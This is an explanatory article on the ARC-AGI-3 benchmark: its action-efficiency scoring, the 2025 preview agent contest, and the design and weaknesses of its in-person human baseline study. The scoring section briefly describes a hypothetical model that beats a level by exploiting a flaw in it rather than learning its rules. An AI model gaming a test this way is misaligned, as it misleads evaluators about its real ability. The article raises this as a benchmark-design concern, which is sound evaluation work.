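# Human baseline testing and scoring in ARC-AGI-3

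## What ARC-AGI-3 is and what was claimed about people at its launch

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems. It consists of 135 small puzzle games, which the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation, calls environments. The games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The Foundation released the benchmark on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the results so far: "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Frontier AI here means the most capable models from the leading companies.

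The 100% means that people finished every environment, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score that drops quickly as a model uses more moves than a person would. A model could therefore finish every environment and still score far below 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report on the launch, included the caveat that machines and humans "aren't measured on the same scale."

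The AI figure is also long out of date. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September 2026, reported 62.7% for a newer model. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, though only with a special test setup.

### The Foundation and its earlier benchmarks

ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019 with a paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which proposed judging a system by how efficiently it learns new skills. Chollet and Mike Knoop later founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has held a prize competition every year since 2024. Greg Kamradt is the foundation's president.

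ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for the 2019 version. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept that format but required several steps of reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's technical report, gives the average time a person needs per task as about 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds for ARC-AGI-2. AI systems have since improved greatly on both, and the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, according to Faisal.

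In those two benchmarks the solver has all the evidence from the start, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to act to learn anything. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's report on the previous year's competition, describes this as the first major change of format since 2019 and gives the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI."

### What a player meets

The screen is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. After each action by the player, the picture changes, sometimes with a short animation such as an object sliding across the screen, and then stays still until the next action. The Foundation chose turn-based play because it wanted the difficulty to come from reasoning, and a real-time game would also have tested reflexes.

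Players have at most seven controls, apart from a reset that restarts the level. ARC Prize's documentation page *Actions* lists four direction keys, a fifth key whose effect varies (it might rotate or pick up an object), a click on any cell, and an undo. Each environment uses some of these, and the screen highlights the ones that are available. Where clicking is available, though, nothing marks which cells respond to it. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) count 4,096 options each turn for a player who can click anywhere, compared with four for a player who has only the arrow keys.

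The Foundation added the undo button and the highlighting in response to a trial run. It put three environments online as a preview in July 2025, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that too many players had been unsure which inputs were valid. In the finished benchmark, players can see which buttons work but still have to discover what the buttons do.

Each input that the environment registers counts as one action. Thinking doesn't count as an action, and neither does a model's use of tools, such as running code to test an idea.

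According to the announcement, ARC-AGI-3 has "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals." Each environment is identified by a four-character code, such as ls20. The developers also have longer names for the environments but keep them private because a descriptive name could give away the goal. The main sign of success is that a new level appears.

Every environment has at least six levels, which the player takes in order. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts six to ten levels in each of the 25 public environments, and 183 in total. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that shows the basic interaction without words. After that, the difficulty is meant to come from combining earlier lessons, and the designers considered it a mistake for an environment to merely scale up a single idea. Levels also keep introducing new elements. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner,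 2026) notes that a later level may add a new object or a new condition for winning, so a theory that explains everything the player has seen can still fail there.

The Foundation designed each environment so that a person could finish it within about 20 minutes, and expected most to take only a few.

### An example: ls20

The environment ls20 was part of the 2025 preview and is still open to the public. The screen shows a maze from above. The player moves a small block with the arrow keys, which are the only controls. A box elsewhere in the maze contains a symbol, and an icon at the edge of the screen shows a symbol that doesn't quite match it. A row of small marks gets shorter as the player moves.

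Sawtell-Rickson (2025), who wrote programs by hand to play the preview, explains the rules in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*. The player, who is not told these rules, has to make the two symbols match in colour, shape and rotation, and then reach the box before the row of marks runs out.

The player changes the symbol by stepping on a switch in the maze. The change appears on a different part of the screen, so somebody watching only the block would conclude that the switch does nothing. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, reports that AI models make this mistake when their software sends them a list of changed cells instead of the full picture.

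According to Rudakov and colleagues, the first level of the preview version required only movement and one change of shape. The second level added pellets that replenish the player's moves, and the third added colour. By the eighth and last level, the player could see only part of the map. The current version progresses similarly. Zeng and colleagues write that each refuelling station in its second level works only once, and that in the fifth level the marker that rotates the symbol moves around, so the player has to time reaching it.

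A wrong guess about how the refuelling stations work can waste many actions. One AI agent in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues assumed that it could use a station repeatedly. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign of a problem, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. A person could easily make the same mistake and waste actions in the same way.

The first level of ls20 is simple enough to win by luck. The Foundation's engineers mapped the states the level can reach and calculated that a player who picks actions at random wins it 1 time in 355. They generally wanted random play to win a level no more than 1 time in 10,000, but they accepted some lucky wins in tutorial levels.

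### What players need to know beforehand

The designers restricted themselves to Core Knowledge priors. A prior is something a player takes for granted before the first move, and the term Core Knowledge comes from work by the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler on the basic understanding of the world that people have from very early in life. The technical report lists four kinds. Players may assume that objects persist and can move, collide or hide one another. They may use simple geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. They may expect basic physics, such as gravity and bouncing. They may also assume that some things on the screen are agents that act with intent and pursue goals.

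In vc33, another public environment, the player shifts volume between objects until their levels match certain heights. In ar25, also public, the player moves pieces and mirror lines until the reflected shapes fit a target.

Language is out, and so are numbers, recognisable pictures such as a flower or a key, and conventions like green for "go." The Foundation's reason is that it wants to test reasoning and not acquired knowledge. For AI models this makes a real difference, because they have learned from far more text than anybody could read, and a word or a familiar symbol on the screen would let a model recall an answer that it is supposed to discover. The rule presumably also helps to keep the test fair between people who grew up with different scripts and customs. (Researchers do call the symbol in ls20 a key and its target a door, but on the screen they are only coloured shapes.)

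Each environment also has to be new, because copying existing video games would have made prior knowledge useful again. To compare two of their own environments, the designers asked whether a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the environments were probably too similar.

Some acquired knowledge still helps in the games. A shrinking row of marks showing how many moves are left is a video game convention, and so are the three lives a player has in ls20's first level. Neither follows from knowing about objects or gravity. When writing a function to read the row, Sawtell-Rickson noticed that some facts about it, namely that it was a counter, would stay in place and would run down, "come naturally to me but not to a new solver." This gives people who play games an advantage, though probably a small one, since a few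 moves are enough to see the row shrink.

### The three sets of environments

The Foundation divided the 135 environments into three sets.

| Set | Environments | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Shows the format; anyone can play |
| Semi-private | 55 | Tests AI models through their companies' online interfaces (APIs) |
| Fully private | 55 | Decides the prize competition |

The middle set is only semi-private because testing a company's model through an API sends the environments to that company's computers, which creates a small risk that they leak. Very few partners have access to the fully private set.

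ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden environments for every public one. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for each private one, and the Foundation came to regret making so much material public. It believes that AI companies' models had trained, accidentally or deliberately, on large numbers of tasks resembling the public ones. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, in which the model's written reasoning used the correct colour for each number code although the prompt never mentioned the colours or the benchmark's name. This shows familiarity with the format but doesn't prove that the model had trained on similar tasks. It was still reason enough for the Foundation to keep most of the new environments hidden.

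The public set is also easier, for both people and AI. The Foundation picked it for clarity and fun, and deliberately gave the hidden environments different mechanics. Someone who plays ls20 in a browser and finds it manageable has therefore learned little about the 110 hidden environments, which outsiders cannot see.

Sources differ on the size of the benchmark. Before the launch, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series, projected more than 150 environments with over 1,000 levels. The announcement referred to "hundreds" of environments and "thousands" of levels. If the hidden environments have about as many levels each as the public ones, the benchmark's 135 environments contain roughly 1,000 levels. The larger numbers may include candidate environments that the Foundation built and then dropped.

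### How the Foundation worded the claim

The Foundation has stated the human result in more than one way, the shortest being "Humans score 100%." In the abstract of the technical report, dated two days after the announcement, it wrote that "humans can solve 100% of the environments," where solving means completing every level on a first attempt. This wording is more careful because it describes what people can do collectively and doesn't give any individual a score. The web pages for individual environments use the short version. For example, the results table in ARC Prize's *Task lp85* lists humans at 100%, in the same column as the scores of AI models.

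Rudakov and colleagues cite the Foundation for the same contrast at the 2025 preview, with people at 100% and frontier models at 0%. But in its review of the preview's first month, ARC Prize wrote that "Most humans beat the games."

The 0.26% in the launch sentence is the score of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The technical report lists a Google model slightly higher, at 0.37%. Both scores come from the 55 semi-private environments, while the claim about people covers all 135.

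Zeng and colleagues, who use the benchmark, give the number another meaning. They plot their AI results against a human line at 100 and note that it is there "by construction." A player who uses exactly the human reference number of actions on every level scores 100 on the efficiency scale, so the line would be at 100 however well or badly people had played.

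## Why learning is measured by counting actions

The Foundation counts actions because it treats the number a player needs as a measure of how well the player learns. The abstract of its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, describes the benchmark's subject as "fluid adaptive efficiency on novel tasks." Psychologists use "fluid" for reasoning about something new rather than relying on existing knowledge. Fluid adaptive efficiency therefore refers to how few resources a player uses while adapting to an unfamiliar task.

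The ARC-AGI-3 report lists data, time, computing power and risk as things a player could use up, and describes an "opinionated decision" to combine them all into one number. This number is action efficiency, or how many turns a player takes to solve a new environment on first contact. It reflects data and risk fairly well, since every action shows the player one more state of the game and brings one more chance of losing, but it doesn't reflect time or computing power, because thinking between actions isn't counted.

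### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The idea goes back to Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet objected to judging AI systems by their skill at a known task, because developers can produce skill without intelligence by building in knowledge or training on unlimited data. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it picks up new skills across a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how hard it was to generalise from that experience.

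Chollet also gives a formula. In simplified form, each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full version takes the expected value of this fraction over the ways training might go, weights it by how much the tester values the task, and averages over all tasks. Skill is the level of performance the system reaches. Generalization difficulty measures, from 0 to 1, how much the simplest behaviour that worked in training would have to change to work in the test. Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning.

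Experience is the part that matters most for ARC-AGI-3, and Chollet defines it step by step. The experience a learner gains at step *t* is

$$E_t = H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_t) - H(\text{Sol} \mid \text{IS}_t, \text{data}_t)$$

Here *H* is the length of the shortest program that produces a solution (Sol) from whatever stands after the bar. IS is the learner in its current state, and data is what it has just seen. If the new data makes the solution much easier to write down, the step provided a lot of experience. If the data is irrelevant, or the learner already knew it, the step provided none. (The full formula then adds up the steps and divides by the length of the solution.)

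No program can compute *H* exactly, so a practical test needs a stand-in. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions as a stand-in for experience and fixes the skill term by requiring the player to complete the level. It does not quantify the other two terms, priors and generalization difficulty. The designers try to keep priors equal by relying only on Core Knowledge, and to keep generalization difficulty high by making the environments new and hiding most of them.

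This is close to how Chollet recommended comparing people with machines. Both should face the same tasks, aim for the same threshold of skill and start with similar priors. The more intelligent one is whichever reaches the threshold with less experience on average. Chollet treated efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as separate measures that others might want to add, so the technical report goes beyond his 2019 definition by including them in the action count.

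In the 2019 paper, Chollet listed ARC-AGI-1's marking of each answer as right or wrong among its weaknesses. He suggested that a better test, similar to ARC-AGI-3, might let the test-taker keep asking for new examples, with feedback on each answer, until it could answer any of them reliably. The score would be the amount of feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 is less strict, since a player has to win each level only once.

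### Earlier ways of scoring efficiency

The scoring also borrows from robot navigation. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

$$\text{SPL} = \text{average over all test runs of } \left( S \times \frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)} \right)$$

For each run, *S* is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it didn't, *ℓ* is the length of the shortest possible path, and *p* is the length of the path the robot took. A robot scores 0.5 if it always arrives but travels twice as far as necessary, or if it takes the shortest path in half of its runs and fails in the rest. Anderson and colleagues considered 0.5 a good result in an unfamiliar building, and suggested testing people to find out what a good score is for a given set of buildings.

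ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of distance. Navigation researchers had already tried this. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) describes a variant called Success weighted by Number of Actions, which penalises a robot for turning on the spot even though turning doesn't lengthen its path.

The more important change from SPL is the baseline. SPL compares a robot's path with the shortest one, which only somebody with a map could be sure of taking, so even a perfect explorer would usually score below 1. ARC-AGI-3 compares a player with people who were also seeing the environment for the first time. Their action counts already include some exploration, so a player can explore a reasonable amount and still get full marks.

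The other source is the research group of Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play simple video games, 90 in all, with 20 people on each. The players knew which keys they could use but had to work out the rest, and every object was a plain coloured block. The researchers plotted the number of levels each player had won against the number of steps taken, and summarised the curve as

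$$\kappa = \frac{w}{n} \times \frac{w}{s}$$

Here *w* is the number of levels the player won, *n* is the number of levels in the game, and *s* is the number of steps the player took. In a five-level game, a player who wins every level in 500 steps gets 1 × 5/500, or 0.01, and a player who wins three levels in 300 steps gets 0.6 × 3/300, or 0.006. Long games produce low values for everyone, so κ can only be used to compare players within a single game. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem by comparing each player's result on a level with people's results on the same level before averaging.

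### Does a low count show good learning?

*ARC Prize 2025* equates two kinds of efficiency in the phrase "action efficiency (i.e., learning efficiency)." The reasoning is that intelligence is efficient learning and that each action is a unit of experience. Since the total on a first run covers both finding out the rules and applying them, a player who needs fewer actions has learned better.

People can reasonably reject the premise that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to this efficiency, but accepts that it is one way intelligence shows itself. A wise and knowledgeable person who is slow to pick up new games would be a counterexample. Chollet had already written that his paper aims to give a definition researchers can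 use, not the "one true" definition. That seems good enough for a benchmark, but it means ARC Prize was stating a choice of definition, not a finding, when it wrote "Intelligence is efficiency" in its review of the 2025 preview.

Treating an action as a unit of experience is more problematic. ARC Prize wrote in September 2026 that action efficiency "measures how much experience with an environment was required." But by Chollet's definition, ten steps along an empty corridor provide no experience, while a single click that reveals a rule may provide a great deal, even though the steps count as ten actions and the click as one.

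Comparing players with people on the same level helps, because the people had to do the same walking. But the walking still makes differences in learning look smaller. Suppose a level takes 40 actions of walking, and a person needs 10 more to work out the rules while a model needs 20. The model experimented twice as much as the person, but its total of 60 actions is only 20% higher than the person's 50. If the model is the better learner, its advantage also looks smaller than it is.

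An advantage of counting all actions together is that nobody has to decide what each one was for. ARC Prize distinguishes between exploration, which means actions that probe the rules, and execution, which means actions that carry out a strategy. In practice the two are hard to separate. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played the public environments. They point out that a player who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake, and that the actions alone don't show which. Players also sometimes pursued the goal and gathered information at the same time.

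Because the total combines exploration and execution, a quick learner who executes carelessly can get the same count as a slow learner who executes perfectly. The technical report roughly separates the two by comparing the fewest actions anybody would need with full knowledge of the rules to the fewest that testers needed on a first run, and attributing the difference to exploration. Some of the difference must also come from slips and poor planning, so this method probably overstates how many actions go to exploration.

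The most serious problem is prior knowledge, since a player who already knows a rule doesn't need to use actions to discover it. In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues reported that their program, EMPA, learned more efficiently than people, as measured in steps, on roughly two-thirds of 90 games. A standard deep learning algorithm was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of them. But EMPA was given a list of the objects on the screen, and it only considered rules that could be expressed in the language the games were written in. The researchers left open whether it would do as well in games that matched its assumptions less closely.

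Today's language models have nothing so specific built in, but their training text covers many puzzles. Liu and colleagues found that AI agents compared the environment lf52 to peg solitaire and ft09 to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle. People made such comparisons about as often. The agents identified 7.3% to 11.3% of mechanisms before seeing them work, depending on the agent, compared with 4.0% for people. The human figure may be too low, since people don't say everything they think. Both agents and people had to see most mechanisms work before identifying them, so prior knowledge can account for only part of a low action count in these games.

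Hiding new environments stops a model from recalling a solution but not from recognising a familiar kind of puzzle. In 2019, Chollet advised against using such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes. Taken literally, this advice would rule out every large language model.

### Four difficult cases

Counting actions ignores how long a player thinks. A player who thinks for an hour before each move ranks above someone who finishes in five minutes with a few more actions, though most people would call the second player the quicker learner. Chollet's definition also ignores time. In practice, human testers had a time limit and long runs by AI models cost money, so neither could think indefinitely.

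An AI agent can do trial and error while it thinks, instead of in the game. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested agents that write a simulator of the environment, based on the rules as they understand them, and can try out plans there before making a move. In the most demanding version, the agent also replays its past actions in the simulator and checks that every predicted screen matches what really happened. None of the work in the simulator counts as an action. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, this version completed every level of the 25 public environments with fewer than half as many actions as the human baseline.

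Counting actions penalises brute force, which the technical report lists as an advantage, but only when the brute force takes place inside the environment. An agent with an accurate simulator could try a million sequences of moves and submit the shortest one that works.

Even so, the agent has to learn the rules before it can simulate them. A simulator contains only what the agent has observed or guessed, so searching it can't reveal how an unseen part of the game behaves. The search mostly saves actions during execution. Rodionov also tested a version that could keep only written notes, though it could still run short scripts. It completed every level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, so much of the saving doesn't depend on maintaining a simulator. Some of it may come from familiarity with the public environments, since GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than they are.

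A player who wins the first level of ls20 by pressing keys at random has learned nothing but still gets full credit if the action count is low. Anderson and colleagues wanted to exclude lucky successes in navigation by making the robot announce that it had arrived, so that it could not "merely stumble upon the goal." ARC-AGI-3 requires no such announcement, and a level ends as soon as the player meets its win condition.

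Later levels test understanding because they build on the same rules, and they carry more weight in the score. This test is useful because some wins come from luck or partial understanding. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 AI runs in which some agents completed an early level without learning a rule they could use afterwards.

Bad luck can also distort the count. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a level in which players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice made the lowest possible count impossible to achieve. This was one reason the Foundation changed its human baseline in April 2026.

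A shortcut can also make the action count misleading. The technical report describes a hypothetical level that takes people 20 actions and that a model finishes in 2 by finding an exploit. By the count alone, the model learned ten times as efficiently as people did, though it may only have found a flaw in the level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* deals with this by allowing only a small bonus for beating the human count. A model that did learn ten times as efficiently would get the same small bonus, so the score is a poor measure of how far ahead a model is once it has passed people.

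### The 2025 preview

The Foundation first tried the measure on a large number of people in the preview that began in July 2025. In about a month, over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games. The Foundation plotted their levels against their actions, as Tenenbaum's group had done, and the charts showed large differences between levels and between players. Some people practised until they reached the theoretical minimum number of actions.

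The Foundation nevertheless decided not to use these data for official scoring and to run a controlled study for the full benchmark instead. The data came from logged-in players, some of whom might have played anonymously before. A player's first recorded game was therefore not necessarily their first game, and anyone who had practised would have needed fewer actions to explore. Tsividis and colleagues had faced the same problem, so they asked players after each game whether they had played it before and excluded the games they had.

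AI agents had their own contest during the preview, from 18 July to 19 August. Developers could practise on the three public environments, and the Foundation judged the entries on three hidden ones. It received 12 entries and tested 8 of them on the hidden environments. ARC Prize published these results:

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
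| Blind Squirrel | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, and it tried those actions more often. In vc33 it clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it started finding the cells that respond. The technical report describes both this agent and the runner-up as exploring as much as they could to try to win by chance. Rudakov and colleagues, who built Explore It Till You Solve It, report a limit of eight hours at ten actions a second, which left room for 288,000 actions across the three environments. StochasticGoose used almost nine-tenths of them.

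The score was an early version of the comparison with people, based on preliminary human results, but it didn't determine the rankings. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*, the teams competed to complete the most levels. Blind Squirrel therefore came second with 13 levels, even though Fluxonian, which used a language model, scored higher while completing only 5 levels.

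Levels won and score diverge even more at the bottom of the table. Tomas Engine, a language model agent that often crashed, won one level and scored 3.70%, while GuidedRandomAgent won 11 and scored 2.24%. A single level won within 79 actions could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that Tomas Engine learned anything. GuidedRandomAgent took more than 3,600 actions per level won, which is much stronger evidence that it learned very little.

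## How members of the public were tested

When ARC Prize announced the controlled study in August 2025, it planned to test more than 200 people. It eventually tested more than twice that number at a dedicated centre in San Francisco.

### A session step by step

The centre held 90-minute sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. In its April 2026 post on the study, ARC Prize writes that nobody ever mentioned the Foundation or AI testing to the participants. The post gives no reason, but one benefit is that participants had no name to look up and no cause to see the session as a contest against machines.

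Instructions in an on-screen window listed the available controls but did not explain how any particular environment worked. According to ARC Prize, people received no other instructions.

Participants then went through a series of candidate environments, which the Foundation was still deciding whether to keep. According to the technical report, they had up to 30 minutes on each environment and got a prompt to finish at the 20-minute mark. They could also give up earlier and go on to the next one.

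Each person had one attempt at each environment and couldn't go back to a level they had completed, so that the counts would reflect learning and not memory.

This rule was easy to enforce because most of the environments were still unpublished. The exceptions were the preview environments, such as ls20, which anyone could have played at home from July 2025. The Foundation doesn't mention in its accounts asking participants about earlier play, though Tsividis and colleagues had asked theirs.

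Participants also gained experience with this kind of game as they moved from one environment to the next. By their sixth environment, they had probably spent more than half an hour using the same few controls, and they knew that each game had a hidden rule to find. They may therefore have needed fewer actions on their first run at a later environment than someone new to these games.

### What the pay rewarded

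Participants received between $115 and $140 for the session, plus $5 for each environment they solved. The fixed pay alone was $77 to $93 an hour. Solving three environments would have added $15, so most of their pay didn't depend on performance.

Participants earned the bonus for solving an environment, no matter how many actions they took, although the Foundation would use the action counts to score AI systems. Taking longer on one environment, however, left them less time for the next.

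In an online discussion after the launch, one person who believed they had been a tester recalled that the instructions mentioned keeping the number of actions low, but that the pay favoured speed. They therefore expected the human action counts to be higher than necessary. This is one anonymous recollection, but the published pay scheme shows the same incentive. If testers did put speed ahead of saving actions, the human baseline is somewhat easier for AI models to match, because testers with a reason to save actions would have used fewer.

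The bonus also gave people a reason to skip hard environments. The technical report describes a small group who rushed through the environments with little effort, often abandoning difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation excluded their sessions and attributed the behaviour to a misunderstanding of the incentive. But these participants may have understood it, since unsolved environments earned no bonus.

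The report doesn't give the number of excluded sessions or define low effort. The anonymous tester recalled playing 25 environments in 90 minutes, an average of less than four minutes each. That session may have been excluded, or the tester may just have played quickly.

### What counted as an attempt

The Foundation counted a play session as an attempt if it had more than 30 actions and lasted less than 30 minutes. The action minimum excludes sessions in which someone opened an environment, pressed a few keys and left. This is reasonable for a study of action counts, because such sessions show very little about how people learn.

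The limit also removes some failures. A person who quit after 25 actions because the environment baffled them isn't counted as having failed. If applied as written, the upper limit also leaves out anyone who was still playing at the 30-minute cutoff. Both limits, and the exclusion of low-effort sessions, therefore tend to raise the recorded success rate, but the published totals don't show by how much.

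### Do actions before a restart count?

Participants could restart their current level at any time. According to ARC Prize, restarting once in the public version of the software returns the player to the start of the current level, and restarting again immediately afterwards restarts the whole game. The testing centre presumably blocked full-game restarts, since participants couldn't replay completed levels.

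According to the technical report, some people restarted a level after finding the solution to complete it more efficiently. Suppose a player spends 60 actions working out a level, restarts, and then completes it in 15. The player's count could be 15 or 75, depending on whether the actions before the restart are included. A count of 15 would measure a rehearsed performance and set a standard for AI models five times as strict as a count of 75 would.

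Neither the technical report nor ARC Prize's official scoring page states which count the Foundation used. The scoring page lists "retries" among the things that don't count as actions, but the technical report's longer wording, "retries within the model itself," shows that this refers to a model's internal processing, not to a player restarting a level.

The evidence is mixed on whether actions taken before a restart counted toward a participant's total. Rodionov reports that for AI agents the restart itself counts as an action, which would be odd if it also erased all the actions before it. But the technical report describes participants' restarts as a way to improve efficiency, and the only drawback it mentions is extra time. If earlier actions counted, restarting after finding the solution would usually have made the total worse.

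The Foundation has published step-by-step recordings of 342 human playthroughs of the 25 public environments. Researchers could use them to calculate the counts both ways and see which matches the official baseline. The recordings for the 110 hidden environments are not public.

### The totals, and where they disagree

According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments, playing for 427.9 hours in total. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, with medians of 8.1 minutes for successful attempts and 5.9 minutes for unsuccessful ones.

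The unsuccessful attempts were shorter because most people who failed gave up well before the time limit. A minority kept going for a long time, and without the attempts of 20 minutes or more, the median unsuccessful attempt drops from 5.9 to 4.7 minutes. Some of those who gave up might have solved the environment with more patience or a larger bonus.

The Foundation's April post gives the number of participants as 458, but the version of the technical report dated six days later gives 486. The Foundation doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may leave out people whose sessions the Foundation excluded. It described them as a small group, which fits a difference of 28 people, or about 6% of the total. The lower figure may also count only people who played environments that ended up in the benchmark.

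There is a larger discrepancy in how much each person played. The technical report states that participants completed about nine environments per session on average, but 486 people made 2,893 attempts, or only about six each. Reading "completed" as "solved" doesn't explain the difference, because nobody can solve more environments than they attempt. If some people came more than once, the average per session would be even lower.

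The definition of an attempt could explain much of this. A participant who opened nine environments and left three of them within 30 actions would have six counted attempts. But three short tries would normally take a few minutes, and recorded play adds up to 53 minutes per person in a 90-minute session. Arrivals, instructions and breaks must have taken some of the remaining time. If the Foundation left out attempts that reached the 30-minute cutoff, those would account for a lot more of it.

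Excluded sessions can't be the whole explanation. The 2,893 attempts would average nine per person only if about 165 of the 486 participants contributed none, which is far more than a small group.

The accounts also differ on how many people played each environment. According to the technical report, exactly 10 members of the public tested each one. In the public data, 24 of the 25 environments have between 10 and 15 plays. The other, lp85, has 54, which ARC Prize attributes to its early use in the July 2025 preview. The 414 candidate environments average only seven counted attempts each. ARC Prize may have stopped testing some candidates early when they were clearly too hard, and some plays may have been too short to count.

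In a forum post, momom2, a critic who had read the whole technical report, complained of "a number of incoherences in the stated methodology" but called them "non-central." That description of these discrepancies is fair. They give no reason to doubt the action counts of the people who finished a level, though they make it hard to know what share of the people who tried an environment solved it.

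### Differences from the ARC-AGI-2 study

The Foundation had already tested members of the public for its previous benchmark. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes up to 34 people at a time working individually in a conference room. Participants filled in a short survey and went through a tutorial on the interface, then received tasks at random.

| | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
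| Participants | 407 | 486 |
| Schedule | Three rounds, November 2024 to May 2025 | Three days a week |
| Pay for 90 minutes | $115–150, plus $5 per task solved | $115–140, plus $5 per environment solved |
| Shortest attempt counted | Just over 5 seconds | 31 actions |
| Attempts counted | 13,405 | 2,893 |
| Median length of an attempt | 2.3 minutes | 7.4 minutes |

The Foundation changed the schedule to help the designers. When large rounds were two to three months apart, a designer could wait a long time to learn that a puzzle confused people. With sessions every few days, the Foundation could test an environment, revise it and test it again, as well as measure how people played.

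ARC Prize calls the ARC-AGI-3 study "the most exhaustive human testing study in the ARC-AGI series to date," and it did have the most participants. The ARC-AGI-2 study recorded more than four times as many attempts, though, because its tasks were much shorter. It also counted nearly everyone who looked at a task, so its success rates leave out fewer quick failures.

### How typical were the participants?

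According to the technical report, the participants were members of the general public from a range of professions, and the Foundation didn't select them for any special training or ability. In a post, ARC Prize adds that they varied in education, income and age, and that "We did not control for one particular demographic," meaning it didn't try to match the group to any wider population. In the same post, it calls the people who played each environment a "small uncontrolled panel."

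Soon after the launch, critics objected online that people who sign up to solve puzzles aren't typical. Chollet replied that a large fraction of the testers were unemployed or underemployed. He contrasted them with graduate students at elite universities and with the PhD-level experts that many other AI benchmarks use for comparison.

Chollet's reply is a good answer to the suspicion that the Foundation had recruited an elite, but not to the objection about who signs up, because people without a full-time job can also like puzzles. Unemployment mostly shows that a person has time for a 90-minute session, possibly on a weekday when others are at work. San Francisco also has an unusually large share of graduates and technology workers, so some of its unemployed are presumably software engineers.

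The pay weakens the critics' objection somewhat. About $130 for an hour and a half also attracts people who want the money, whereas an unpaid study would have attracted mainly people who enjoy puzzles. The low-effort sessions suggest that some participants came mainly for the money. The Foundation hasn't described how it advertised the study, so it is unclear how much people knew about the puzzles when they signed up.

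The best evidence that background may not matter much comes from the ARC-AGI-2 survey, which asked people about their occupation, their experience with technology, programming and mathematics, and how good they were at puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found no clear, statistically significant relationship between any of these answers and performance. If people who considered themselves good at puzzles did no better than the rest, having too many of them in the sample would have little effect on the results.

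There are limits to how far this applies to ARC-AGI-3. The survey covered only people who chose to come, so it can't show how those who stayed away would have done. People also sometimes misjudge their own ability. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, ARC-AGI-2 has no moving objects, lives or dwindling energy, so experience with video games could matter more in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 technical report doesn't similarly compare people's backgrounds with their performance.

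Independent data are scarce. Liu and colleagues collected 144 playthroughs from 64 participants, fewer than six per public environment. Their participants thought aloud, which may have changed how carefully they chose their actions. The sample is too small, and too different from the group tested in San Francisco, to show whether that group was typical.

A few ordinary people solving an environment is enough to show that people can solve it, even if they were better than average. But measuring how efficiently a typical person plays requires a typical sample. The small panels also make that measurement less reliable, because with only about ten people per environment, two or three unusually good players can noticeably lower the reference count for a level. These chance effects should partly cancel out in an average over 55 environments, but a bias across the whole sample, such as too many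 keen puzzle solvers, would not.

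## How human results decided which environments were kept

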